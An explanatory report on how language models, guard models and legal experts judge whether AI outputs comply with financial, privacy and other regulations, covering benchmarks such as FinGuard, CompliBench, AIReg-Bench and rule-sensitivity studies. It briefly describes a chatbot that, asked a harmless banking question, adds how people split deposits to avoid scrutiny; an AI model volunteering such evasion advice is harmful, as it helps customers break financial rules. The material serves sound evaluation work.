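| Legal expert | Reads the answer, the criterion and the facts, and gives reasons | Minutes of professional time per answer | Experts disagree with each other |
| General model | Gets the same material in a prompt and writes a verdict | A small fee per answer | Two models can report very different violation rates |
| Guard model | Sorts the text into categories it learned in training | Very low, since it can run on the deployer's own computers | Misses violations outside its categories |

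Expert review takes a lot of time. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) told the legal experts in *AIReg-Bench* to expect about 20 minutes per document, so three opinions on each of 120 documents take about 120 hours. Models cost far less, and the expensive ones are not always better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models at checking whether sources support the claims that cite them, and found low-cost models among the most competitive.

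### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 20 of a brokerage chatbot's 200 answers break a rule. A judge flags 25 answers, and 15 of those are real violations. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

precision = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

recall = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

F1 = 2 × 60 × 75 ÷ (60 + 75) = 67

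Accuracy alone would overstate how well this judge performs. It marked 185 of the 200 answers correctly, or 92.5 per cent, but a judge that passed every answer would reach 90 per cent without finding any violations.

A judge with a lower F1 can be better for an audit if it misses fewer violations. In one test in *ReguSim* (2026), which covers financial compliance, GPT-5.4 Mini found every violation, but only 53.8 per cent of its flags were right, for an F1 of 70.0. A simple statistical model found 81.0 per cent of the violations, and 94.4 per cent of its flags were right, for an F1 of 87.2. An auditor with staff to check the flags might still prefer GPT-5.4 Mini, because experts can discard false alarms but would not see the violations that a judge had missed.

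### FinGuard and its benchmark

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for financial rules and a benchmark to compare it with other judges. (FinGuard is unrelated to FinGround, the fact-checker for company reports.) They started with 3,120 public documents from China's main financial regulators. A large general model, Qwen3.5, extracted prohibited behaviours and examples of violations, and a clustering program grouped them. Three senior financial experts then resolved overlaps and added what the model had missed. This produced 11 categories with 35 subcategories, including misleading marketing, forced bundling of products and failure to verify a customer's identity.

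Qwen3.5 also wrote the questions. Some were open requests for help with breaking a rule, others were disguised as routine business, and each had a lawful counterpart. "How to fabricate financial statements", for example, became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". Various models answered the questions, including four whose safety training had been removed, and several Qwen models labelled the answers by majority vote. Dou and colleagues set aside 1,050 exchanges for three financial experts to check, and 1,020 remained in the final benchmark.

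Each exchange has separate labels for the question and the answer.

| | Lawful answer | Unlawful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless question** | 24.2% | 2.9% |
| **Question that seeks a violation** | 44.9% | 28.0% |

In about 30 of the pairs (2.9 per cent), a harmless question led to an unlawful answer. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the model's own elaboration. For example, if a customer asks why her bank asked where a deposit came from, the chatbot might explain the rule correctly but then add how people split deposits to avoid the question. The answers are on average about 17 times as long as the questions, which leaves room for such additions.

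A judge that read only the questions would wrongly pass these 30 answers. It would also wrongly fail the 44.9 per cent of exchanges in which the user asked for something unlawful but the model refused or replied lawfully. Dou and colleagues chose the mix of questions, so the 2.9 per cent is not an estimate for real traffic. Most real customers presumably ask harmless questions, so violating answers to harmless questions could well make up a larger share of a deployed chatbot's violations.

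The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is calculated from the share of violations in the benchmark.

| Judge | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, a general model | 74.26 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3.5, a general model | 78.68 | 64.08 |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 23.94 | 28.87 |
| Qwen3Guard, a guard model, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.16 | 19.42 |
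| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |
| A program that flags everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |

The scores for questions are less informative than they look because nearly three quarters of the questions seek a violation. A program that flags every question gets a higher F1 than GPT-5.1. Violations are rarer among answers, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of only 47.2. Llama Guard 3 scored even lower on answers, so it must have missed about three quarters or more of the unlawful ones, unless its flags were worse than random.

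With its strict setting, Qwen3Guard did better on answers than GPT-5.1, but with its loose setting it did worse than Llama Guard 3. The settings differ only in how they treat content the model labels controversial. An audit report that names a guard model but not its setting therefore omits a detail that can determine the result.

### Why general harm categories miss financial violations

Most guard models learn broad categories such as toxicity and illegal activity, but financial violations are often polite, technical text that breaks a specific provision. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks how to make a payment system less sensitive when it recognises certain business partners, and adds that nobody wants to bypass compliance. The experts labelled this a failure of internal controls because the change would weaken an approved check. Qwen3Guard, Qwen3.5 and a smaller general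 model all classified it as safe.

The guard models also received less information. Dou and colleagues ran them with their usual prompts, which contain their own harm categories, while GPT-5.1 and the other general models received the same prompt as FinGuard, including definitions of the financial risks. Llama Guard 3's score should therefore concern a bank that wants to use it unmodified, but it does not show that a small model cannot learn financial rules. FinGuard has only 8 billion parameters, and its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 22.91 on answers before FinGuard's training.

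That training had two stages. FinGuard first learned from about 496,000 labelled examples. It then wrote practice questions for itself and classified each one eight times. If *s* is the share of those verdicts that matched the intended label, the reward for writing the question was:

reward = exp(−(*s* − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.25²))

The reward is highest when half the verdicts are right, so the practice concentrates on questions the model finds difficult. The practice raised the F1 score on questions from 84.13 to 90.23. It did not cover answers, where the score rose by less than a point.

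### How far FinGuard's result carries

FinGuard had an advantage over its rivals because its training data came from the same pipeline as the benchmark, with the same categories and methods of writing questions. It may have learned patterns specific to that pipeline as well as financial rules. Another test by Dou and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. Experts wrote 100 questions by hand, all seeking violations, based on ten policy documents from sources new to FinGuard. Its F1 was 68.42. None of the questions was harmless, so false alarms were impossible, and the score means that FinGuard caught 52 of the 100. After training on the new documents it caught 88, but the test could not show whether it had also begun to flag harmless questions.

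The benchmark covers one country and one language, and its rules date from when the team collected them. Its definition of an unlawful answer is also too narrow for an output audit. Under the experts' guideline, an answer is unsafe if it provides "actionable guidance, methods, or encouragement for financial violations". The brokerage chatbot's answer that left out the bond fund's bad year is itself a violation, but it doesn't help anyone commit one, so an expert who followed the guideline closely might have passed it.

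The comparison with general models is also out of date. OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.1, so 64.09 is a poor guide to what a general model can do today. Some older general models have also done well elsewhere. On the cases in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), GLM-4.5 averaged 93.65 per cent on major laws such as the GDPR and the EU AI Act, using a version of F1 that averages over the possible verdicts. The cases are real, so the model may have read about some of them in training. Llama Guard 3 scored 28.16 per cent, so general guard models did poorly in both tests.

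### General models as judges of conversations

Whole conversations are harder to judge than single answers. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted an average of 3.7 violations in each of 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, health care and insurance. They preferred violations that a model had failed to notice, to make the test difficult. For each of the agent's turns, the judge had to identify the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

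Gemini 3 Pro caught between 91 and 95 per cent of the violations, depending on the industry, but it got every turn right in only 49 to 57 per cent of the conversations. GPT-5 caught 78 to 84 per cent. Its most common mistake was to apply the wrong guideline. On compliant turns it was often too strict, for instance demanding exact wording where a paraphrase was allowed. On violations it was too lenient and accepted agents that kept talking when they should have transferred the customer to a person.

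Yang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 1,400 airline examples. It caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three industries and judged more whole conversations correctly. This supports the case for small specialised judges, although the training and test data came from the same pipeline, as with FinGuard.

The choice of general model as judge can greatly change the measured violation rate. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge how well eight models followed published rules, then had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 re-mark a sample of the stored answers. On the strict rules in OpenAI's specification for its models, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5 per cent with Gemini as judge, 35.0 per cent with Claude and 42.5 per cent with GPT-5.4. The three judges' results nearly matched on which models complied best, and differed most on the weaker models,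 whose answers were more often borderline.

A deployer can therefore use one model judge to compare two versions of a chatbot, as long as the judge and its prompt stay the same. A violation rate such as 22.5 per cent needs to be reported with the name of the judge, and preferably with the rates from one or two other judges.

### AIReg-Bench: models against legal experts

AIReg-Bench tests judges on technical documentation instead of chatbot answers. Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision. Each excerpt concerned one article of the EU AI Act, and the researchers instructed the model to write subtle breaches into two thirds of the excerpts. Three legal experts, from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, scored each excerpt's probability of compliance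 from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared their scores with the median expert score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median scores. It was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, and its weighted kappa was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest kappa of the ten, at 0.624. It was also far too lenient, scoring above the experts' median on 54.2 per cent of the excerpts and below it on 1.7 per cent. An auditor who used o3-mini would report too few breaches, and a larger sample would not correct this bias.

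Telling the judge to be stricter helped only partly. When the prompt asked GPT-4o for "harsh" scores, its average excess over the experts fell from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, because it lowered the wrong scores. Withholding the text of the article lowered its kappa to 0.654. Training on legal texts did not guarantee a good judge either, since two models trained for legal work had kappas of 0.183 and 0.596.

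The experts agreed only moderately with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure with a similar scale to kappa, was 0.651. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Its median is 5, so a model that gave it a 5 counts as exactly right, even though one of the three experts saw almost no chance of compliance.

Comparing a model with each expert in turn avoids some of this problem. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Each expert was then left out in turn, and a panel of models came closer than that expert to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence that models can grade as consistently as a single expert, at least where the experts agree on what a good answer contains. If all three experts misread the law in the same way, a model that makes the same mistake will score best on this test.

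### What a correct label means

FinGuard's three experts initially agreed on 86.9 per cent of the labels. After discussion they revised 108 labels, and they dropped the 30 exchanges on which they could not agree. A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts would agree by chance. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

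In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their kappa was only 0.14. The step was nearly always present, so they would have agreed about 96.5 per cent of the time by chance. FinGuard's labels are much more evenly divided. If the 86.9 per cent is how often pairs of experts agreed on whether an output was safe or unsafe, the kappa would be roughly 0.7, which is respectable.

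Even so, each exchange already carried labels from the pipeline, which the experts confirmed or revised. People who check an existing answer tend to accept it in doubtful cases, so three experts labelling from scratch might have disagreed more often.

A "correct" label in such a benchmark is the verdict a few experts settled on after discussion. When no court has ruled, their verdict is a reasonable substitute, but it only predicts what a court would decide. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater understands the instructions. The same is true in law when a provision has two plausible readings.

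Removing the disputed cases makes the benchmark cleaner but also easier. Thirty exchanges out of 1,050 would not have changed FinGuard's average much, but an auditor could probably have learned the most about its limits from them. The test of citation checkers kept its 378 disputed cases and had a person settle them. The six models that supplied the original labels matched that person's judgement of whether a source was relevant in 38 to 85 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. A deployer who saw only the results on undisputed cases would not know this.

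Auditors would do better to keep the disputed cases and every expert's verdict on them. They can then report one score for cases on which the experts agreed and another for the rest. Counting a judge as right or wrong on disputed cases makes little sense, but it is useful to know whether the judge flags them as doubtful or gives a confident verdict.

### Correct verdicts with poor legal reasons

General models can explain their verdicts, which may make them seem easier to check. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) examined how good such explanations are in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*. They collected 1,143 Instagram posts by Dutch influencers: 592 disclosed advertisements, 127 hidden advertisements and 424 ordinary posts. After removing disclosures such as "#ad", they asked three small models whether each post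 was advertising under the Dutch advertising codes, and why.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 93, compared with 88 for a simple statistical model that counts words. The F1 scores fell by more than 10 points on 95 posts that human annotators had disagreed on or been unsure about. Adding the text of the codes to the prompt made little difference to the verdicts, and GPT-5 nano's F1 fell from 92 to 90 when it received the codes with explanatory notes. The models may have recognised advertising by its style rather than by applying the rule.

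Two assistants with legal training then looked for seven types of error in 360 explanations from the two better models.

| Error in the explanation | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Cites no rule | 28.6% |
| Cites a rule unclearly | 20.7% |
| Misinterprets the rule | 8.6% |
| Mistakes ordinary details for signs of advertising | 7.4% |
| Invents a citation | 2.6% |
| Invents something about the post | 2.4% |
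| Gives reasons for the opposite verdict | 0.2% |

When the prompt contained only the titles of the codes, about 80 per cent of the explanations cited no rule, compared with 6 per cent or less when it contained their text. The assistants also found the explanations more helpful when the prompt contained the text. The shares in the table are approximate because agreement between the two assistants on a shared set of posts was low (alpha = 0.37).

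A senior legal scholar on Gui and colleagues' team read four of the models' explanations closely. A legal analysis should go through every condition in the Dutch codes' definition of advertising. The models mentioned the right article but skipped conditions, discussed irrelevant provisions and jumped to conclusions. Gui and colleagues compare the result to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". Four explanations are a very small sample, but the finding matters for anyone who has to defend an audit, because a correct verdict can come with an explanation that is useless in a dispute with a regulator. Auditors should therefore check a model's reasons before including them in a report.

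### Reviewing marketing text in stages

A bank may have hundreds of marketing requirements, most of them irrelevant to any one advertisement. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system developed at the US bank Capital One that first selects the relevant requirements and then checks the text against each of them. One example is an email that offers a current account with "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months". The relevant requirement is that an advertisement for a temporary fee waiver must give the date the fee begins.

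The selection stage converts the email and each of 460 requirements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the requirements by their similarity to the email. Keeping the top 50 avoids 89 per cent of the checks and retains, on average, 89 per cent of the relevant requirements. In the second stage, a model with 3 billion parameters writes out its reasoning and decides whether the email violates the requirement. The best version was right 66.5 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would give 50 per cent. It detected 74 per cent of the violations.

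If the two stages' errors are independent, the system finds about 0.89 × 0.74 = 66 per cent of the violations. The reported figures also imply that the second stage wrongly flags about 41 per cent of compliant pairs. At that rate, a fully compliant email checked against 50 requirements would produce about 20 false alarms. The real number might be lower, because the compliant texts in the test closely resembled texts with violations, whereas many of the 50 requirements would be easier to rule out.

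Other language models produced the emails and labels, so these figures may not hold for real marketing. Purpura and colleagues intend the system to be used under human supervision. The selection stage already seems useful, since considering 50 requirements instead of 460 saves a lawyer a lot of time. The second stage needs a stronger model before its verdicts are of much use.

### When a human must decide

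People still have to choose thresholds, settle ambiguous provisions and supply missing facts. A model will usually give a verdict even when these matters are unresolved if the prompt asks for one, so the prompt should allow "unclear" as an answer.

Disagreement between judges is another reason to involve an expert. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which deals with language models in finance, recommends expert review when model judges differ widely, and warns against averaging the difference away. It also recommends calibrating the judges on examples that people have rated. *EADC* (2026) checked its model judge against human scores on 36 answers to compliance questions and found a correlation of 0.82. It describes this as good enough for large-scale marking, with human review for ambiguous cases. A sample of 36 answers is enough to expose a very poor judge, but too small to show how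 well the judge handles rare violations.

An expert should also confirm any violation before the auditors report it as a breach of law, because the deployer may respond by withdrawing a product, compensating customers or notifying a regulator. The expert should read some of the answers that the models passed as well, because an audit that reviews only flagged answers can correct false alarms but will never discover a type of violation that all the models miss.

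Suppose an auditor has 2,000 answers and an expert needs five minutes to read each one, or 167 hours in total. Two different model judges mark the answers first. They both flag 60, both pass 1,740 and disagree on 200. The expert then reads the 60 flagged answers, the 200 disputed ones and a random 150 of those that both judges passed, which takes about 34 hours. If 3 of the 150 turn out to be violations, the judges have probably missed around 35 among the 1,740, and the auditor has to account for these when estimating the violation rate. The expert should mark all 410 answers without seeing the models' verdicts, which could sway the expert's judgment.

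## Whether an automated judge applies the rule it is given

A model judge can agree with legal experts on almost every case without using the rule in its prompt. Suppose a hospital employee sold patients' records to a marketing firm. Most models will call this a violation whichever privacy rule the auditor supplies, because the story sounds like wrongdoing and their training data contained many like it. The verdict is right, but it would stay the same if the rule changed. After the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support software in January 2026, a judge that relied on its training would have kept failing some answers under the old version, even with the new one in its prompt.

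### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, October 2026) measures rule sensitivity, or how often a judge's verdict changes when the rule is removed, swapped or reversed. It tests five open models on 3,946 cases from OmniCompliance-100K, about half of them violations. The cases cover 20 domains, such as the GDPR, money-laundering rules and Reddit's content policy.

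Each model first judged a case with the correct rule. The researchers then kept the case the same and altered the rule in three ways: deleting it, swapping it for a common rule from another domain, and negating it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They skipped the negation if the rule contained neither word. The score for a case is the share of these alterations that changed the verdict.

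Take the rule "A clinic must obtain a patient's written consent before it publishes a photograph of the patient", and a clinic that posted before-and-after pictures without asking. With this rule in the prompt, the judge answers "non-compliant". Its other verdicts might look like this:

| Rule in the prompt | Verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | Non-compliant | 0 |
| "A crypto exchange must keep transfer records for five years" | Compliant | 1 |
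| "A clinic must not obtain a patient's written consent..." | Compliant | 1 |

The score is (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. The models' actual averages were far lower.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Overall score | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
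| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general models were right about 90 to 92 per cent of the time, and removing the rule lowered their accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Two of them did slightly better without it. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the rule made so little difference.

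Llama Guard 3 labeled nearly every case compliant, so it was right about half the time. The model normally sorts text into 14 fixed harm categories and has no field for a custom rule, so the researchers put the rule where the categories usually go. We therefore can't infer much from this result about guard models built for legal rules.

### What score to expect

A score of 0.08 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Sadhu and colleagues calculate how often a verdict would change if a model's second answer had nothing to do with its first. Let *p* be the share of "compliant" verdicts with the correct rule and *q* the share with an altered rule. A verdict can change from compliant to non-compliant, with probability *p*(1 − *q*), or the other way, with probability *q*(1 − *p*):

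chance baseline = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

The baseline is 0.48 to 0.50 for the general models. Llama Guard 3 answered "compliant" 98.5 per cent of the time with the correct rule and 99.6 per cent with an altered one, so its baseline is 0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015 = 0.019. All five models scored significantly below their own baselines.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because a model's verdicts before and after the rule is swapped should be closely related when the case is the same. A more useful comparison is with a judge that faithfully applies whatever rule it receives. After a swap, this judge would clear most of the violations, since a rule about crypto exchanges rarely forbids what a clinic does with photographs. Its verdict would therefore change in about half of the cases. The five models changed their verdicts in 1.5 to 11.8 per cent of cases.

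Deleting the rule gives results that are harder to assess, because without a rule there is no right answer. The prompt for the general models still required one word, "Compliant" or "Non-compliant", so it is not unreasonable for a model to rely on general knowledge.

### Cases in which the rule made a difference

The low scores could also mean that most of the cases are easy. If the verdict is clear from the story alone, even a judge that applies the rule will seldom change its verdict when the rule is removed. To test this, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases that a model had judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2 to 5 per cent of the total, and Llama Guard 3 had 49.

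| Model | Verdicts changed by a swap | Chance baseline | Verdicts changed by negation | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 66.9% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 66.5% | 38.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5% | 69.5% | 51.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

On these cases a swap changed 73 to 100 per cent of verdicts, compared with 1.5 to 12 per cent overall. The models can respond to a rule, but the low overall average hides this because so few of the cases required them to do so.

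Still, the control is weaker evidence that the models read the rule than the percentages suggest. The verdicts in these cases are heavily skewed towards one answer, which raises the chance baseline to about 70 per cent for the general models, and only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded it. The 100 per cent for Llama Guard 3 almost certainly means that the model returned to its usual verdict of "compliant". The researchers also chose cases in which the verdict had already changed once, so a model that was merely unsure about them would be likely to change its verdict again.

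Reversing an obligation should normally reverse the verdict, but for the general models it did so in only a third to a half of the negation cases. The samples are small, with 31 to 53 cases per model. Even so, a model that drops its verdict when the rule changes subject, but often keeps it when "must" becomes "must not", may be reacting more to the rule's topic than to what the rule requires.

### Other datasets, attempted fixes and limits

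Llama 3.3 70B was more sensitive on two other datasets. In ContractNLI, a statement about a contract takes the place of the rule, and the model decides whether an excerpt from the contract supports or contradicts it. The sensitivity score was 0.318 and the accuracy 78.6 per cent. This makes sense because the same excerpt can support one statement and contradict another. On tax and privacy-policy questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the score was 0.255, but accuracy was 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing, so many of the changes behind that score may have been noise. A deployer can't assume that a judge will be as sensitive on one kind of task as on another.

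The researchers tried two ways of making the models use the rule. First, they prompted the models to copy out the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. On the cases where no alteration had changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict, this lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points and did not significantly change the other models' accuracy. Second, they added a pattern associated with compliant or non-compliant cases to a model's internal activity while it answered, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either. These experiments are poor tests of whether either method made the models use the rule, because they measured accuracy. Accuracy on these cases was already about 92 per cent in the two models used in the second experiment, and a prompt that made a model rely on the rule could easily have left it unchanged.

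The study has other limits, most of which Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words, so it omitted the decisive condition if that came later. The prompt that asked for the clause contained the whole rule, but it also changed the instructions, so its results can't isolate the effect of the missing text. The models date from 2024, and all but one are small. They also answered without reasoning first, which matters a great deal.

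### Two rules crossed with two cases

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a related audit that the same team published earlier, in August (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), examined guard models and activation probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its answers). It also checked whether the usual benchmarks can show that a judge uses the rule at all.

High accuracy on a compliance benchmark is often weak evidence that an automated judge compared the text with the law, because a program can score well on some benchmarks without seeing the rule. On OmniCompliance-100K, a program that only counted words separated violations from compliant cases with a score of 0.93 without the rule and 0.90 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On AIReg-Bench, whose labels come from legal experts, the word counter reached 0.957 from the style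 of the documents alone. These results don't show that the better models used the same shortcut.

The team's own probe performed much like the word counter, scoring 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule. When the researchers kept the rule but removed the case, the score fell to 0.563.

To rule out shortcuts, the team wrote 200 sets of four questions. Each set combines two rules with two cases. In one set, the rules let a bank apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance, and the account in question holds $2,500.

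| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones | Violation | Compliant |
| Limit of $5,000 for retail accounts and $1,000 for institutional ones | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each account appears once with each verdict, so neither alone is enough to work out the answer. A judge has to find the type of account, look up its limit and compare two numbers. Random guessing gets all four verdicts right in 1 set out of 16, or 6.25 per cent. A judge whose verdicts don't change with the rule can't get any set completely right.

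| Judge | Sets with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which did not receive the rule | 0 to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, built to apply a policy from the user | 1.0% |
| Best probe, trained on these questions | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 74.4% |

The last two rows come from the same small model from 2024, which went from no complete sets to about three quarters when given room to reason. The team tried this on only 40 sets, with one prompt, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 85 per cent. The improvement is still large, and it suggests that the October scores reflect the limits of instant verdicts more than those of language models in general. However, the questions were mechanical, and comparing $2,500 with $1,000 is much easier than deciding whether an answer is "fair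 and balanced".

Latent Policy Guard cited the right clause in 91 to 95 per cent of cases. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the model changed only 7.1 per cent of its 182 "unsafe" verdicts. Auditors therefore cannot treat a correct citation as proof that the clause decided the verdict.

There is little comparable evidence on newer models. Sadhu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on an earlier set of questions in which only the rule changed. The scores were low and varied a lot with the model and the prompt. But a model could answer those questions just from whether the rule's wording was permissive or prohibitive, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models compared the rule with the case.

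### Verdicts that change with the wording of the question

A judge may also apply the rule differently depending on how the auditor phrases the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers damage to a car's "accessories", and the owner claims for a broken satellite navigation system in the car. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss, using nine wordings. Some differed only in offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the loss was covered, or that it was not covered.

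Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" moved the share of "covered" verdicts from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 70B by 46 percentage points. A company could try several wordings and keep the one that gave the most favourable audit.

The nine wordings make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because some, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", confuse people too. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous in 33 per cent of cases, which is still poor. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the rest and gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

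The researchers also had more than 1,300 people's answers to the same disputes. GPT-4 came closest to these, matching the majority 83 per cent of the time with a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub had cracked and leaked paint, and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from inside the house. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people chose that answer.

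Most of these models were small, and the study chose ones with little training beyond following instructions. It also took the first word of the answer as the verdict. An auditor can't apply these rates to a current model that reasons before it answers, but can easily repeat the test on any judge.

### One regulation, two readings

Better prompts won't help if the rule has two reasonable readings. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a rule in the Thai bar examination. Three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays, each out of 10, using the question, the official grading regulation and a reference answer.

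Under the regulation, a score depends on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points with "unusable" reasoning and 7 to 8 with "good" reasoning. Three essays reached the right conclusion about whether a company was bound by a deal, but didn't cite the section on good faith that decided the question. The regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. One examiner thought it fatal and gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

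Most of the models scored the essays much as the two lenient examiners did. Across the three essays, 22 of the 26 models averaged at least 5 points, and three more averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, but its scores were erratic (0.5, 1 and 5.5). Large and small models from many companies were similarly lenient, so adding more models to a panel would not have added the strict reading.

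By the usual measures of agreement, the models would have looked like better graders than the examiners. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, it was 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners. Nearly all of the models' apparent advantage came from agreeing with each other on a question that the regulation leaves open.

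Sixteen of the 22 models averaged within the lenient examiners' range of 6 to 8 points, four averaged just below it, and two averaged above it. On one essay, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro noticed the missing section but gave 5.5 or 6 points for "acceptable" reasoning, a compromise that no examiner had chosen. The strict reading comes from one person and three essays, so it is unknown how many Thai examiners would share it.

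The study also tested the three leading models without the grading regulation. Their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points, so these newer models evidently did use the regulation where it applied.

If a deployer picks the judge model that agrees best with the average of its experts, it will tend to get one that follows the majority's reading of the rule. This is a danger for an auditor because the regulator may read the rule as the minority does.

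### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this problem "ambiguity collapse". It occurs when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one without the discussion and justification people normally use to choose between them. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand.

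Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to be more concerned when models settle ambiguous terms than when people and institutions do. Many users consult the same few systems, so one interpretation spreads widely. Users often accept a model's confident answer as final, when they might have argued with a colleague. And an interpretation by a court or agency usually has an identifiable author, stated reasons and some form of appeal, which a model's verdict typically lacks.

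The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment of its own, but the argument applies well to output audits. If hundreds of brokerage firms used the same judge, its interpretation of "fair and balanced" could become the industry's working standard without FINRA's approval. But an audit can't leave every ambiguity open, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. The harm in an audit comes mainly from choices that nobody notices, which is another reason to let the judge answer "unclear".

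### Recovering the terms of a contract

Models can sometimes work out what a legal text leaves unsaid. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took three real contracts, hid a clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers then chose among four possible outcomes. The researchers knew what the parties had signed, so they could mark the answers against the hidden clause instead of an expert's opinion.

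One contract was between a rapper and the agency that had booked him a concert, which was cancelled after he was injured. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission anyway, unless its gross negligence was to blame. Across the three contracts, lay readers picked the right outcome 55 per cent of the time and lawyers 59 per cent. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were right 88 per cent of the time. On another 119 contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, they were right 87 per cent of the time.

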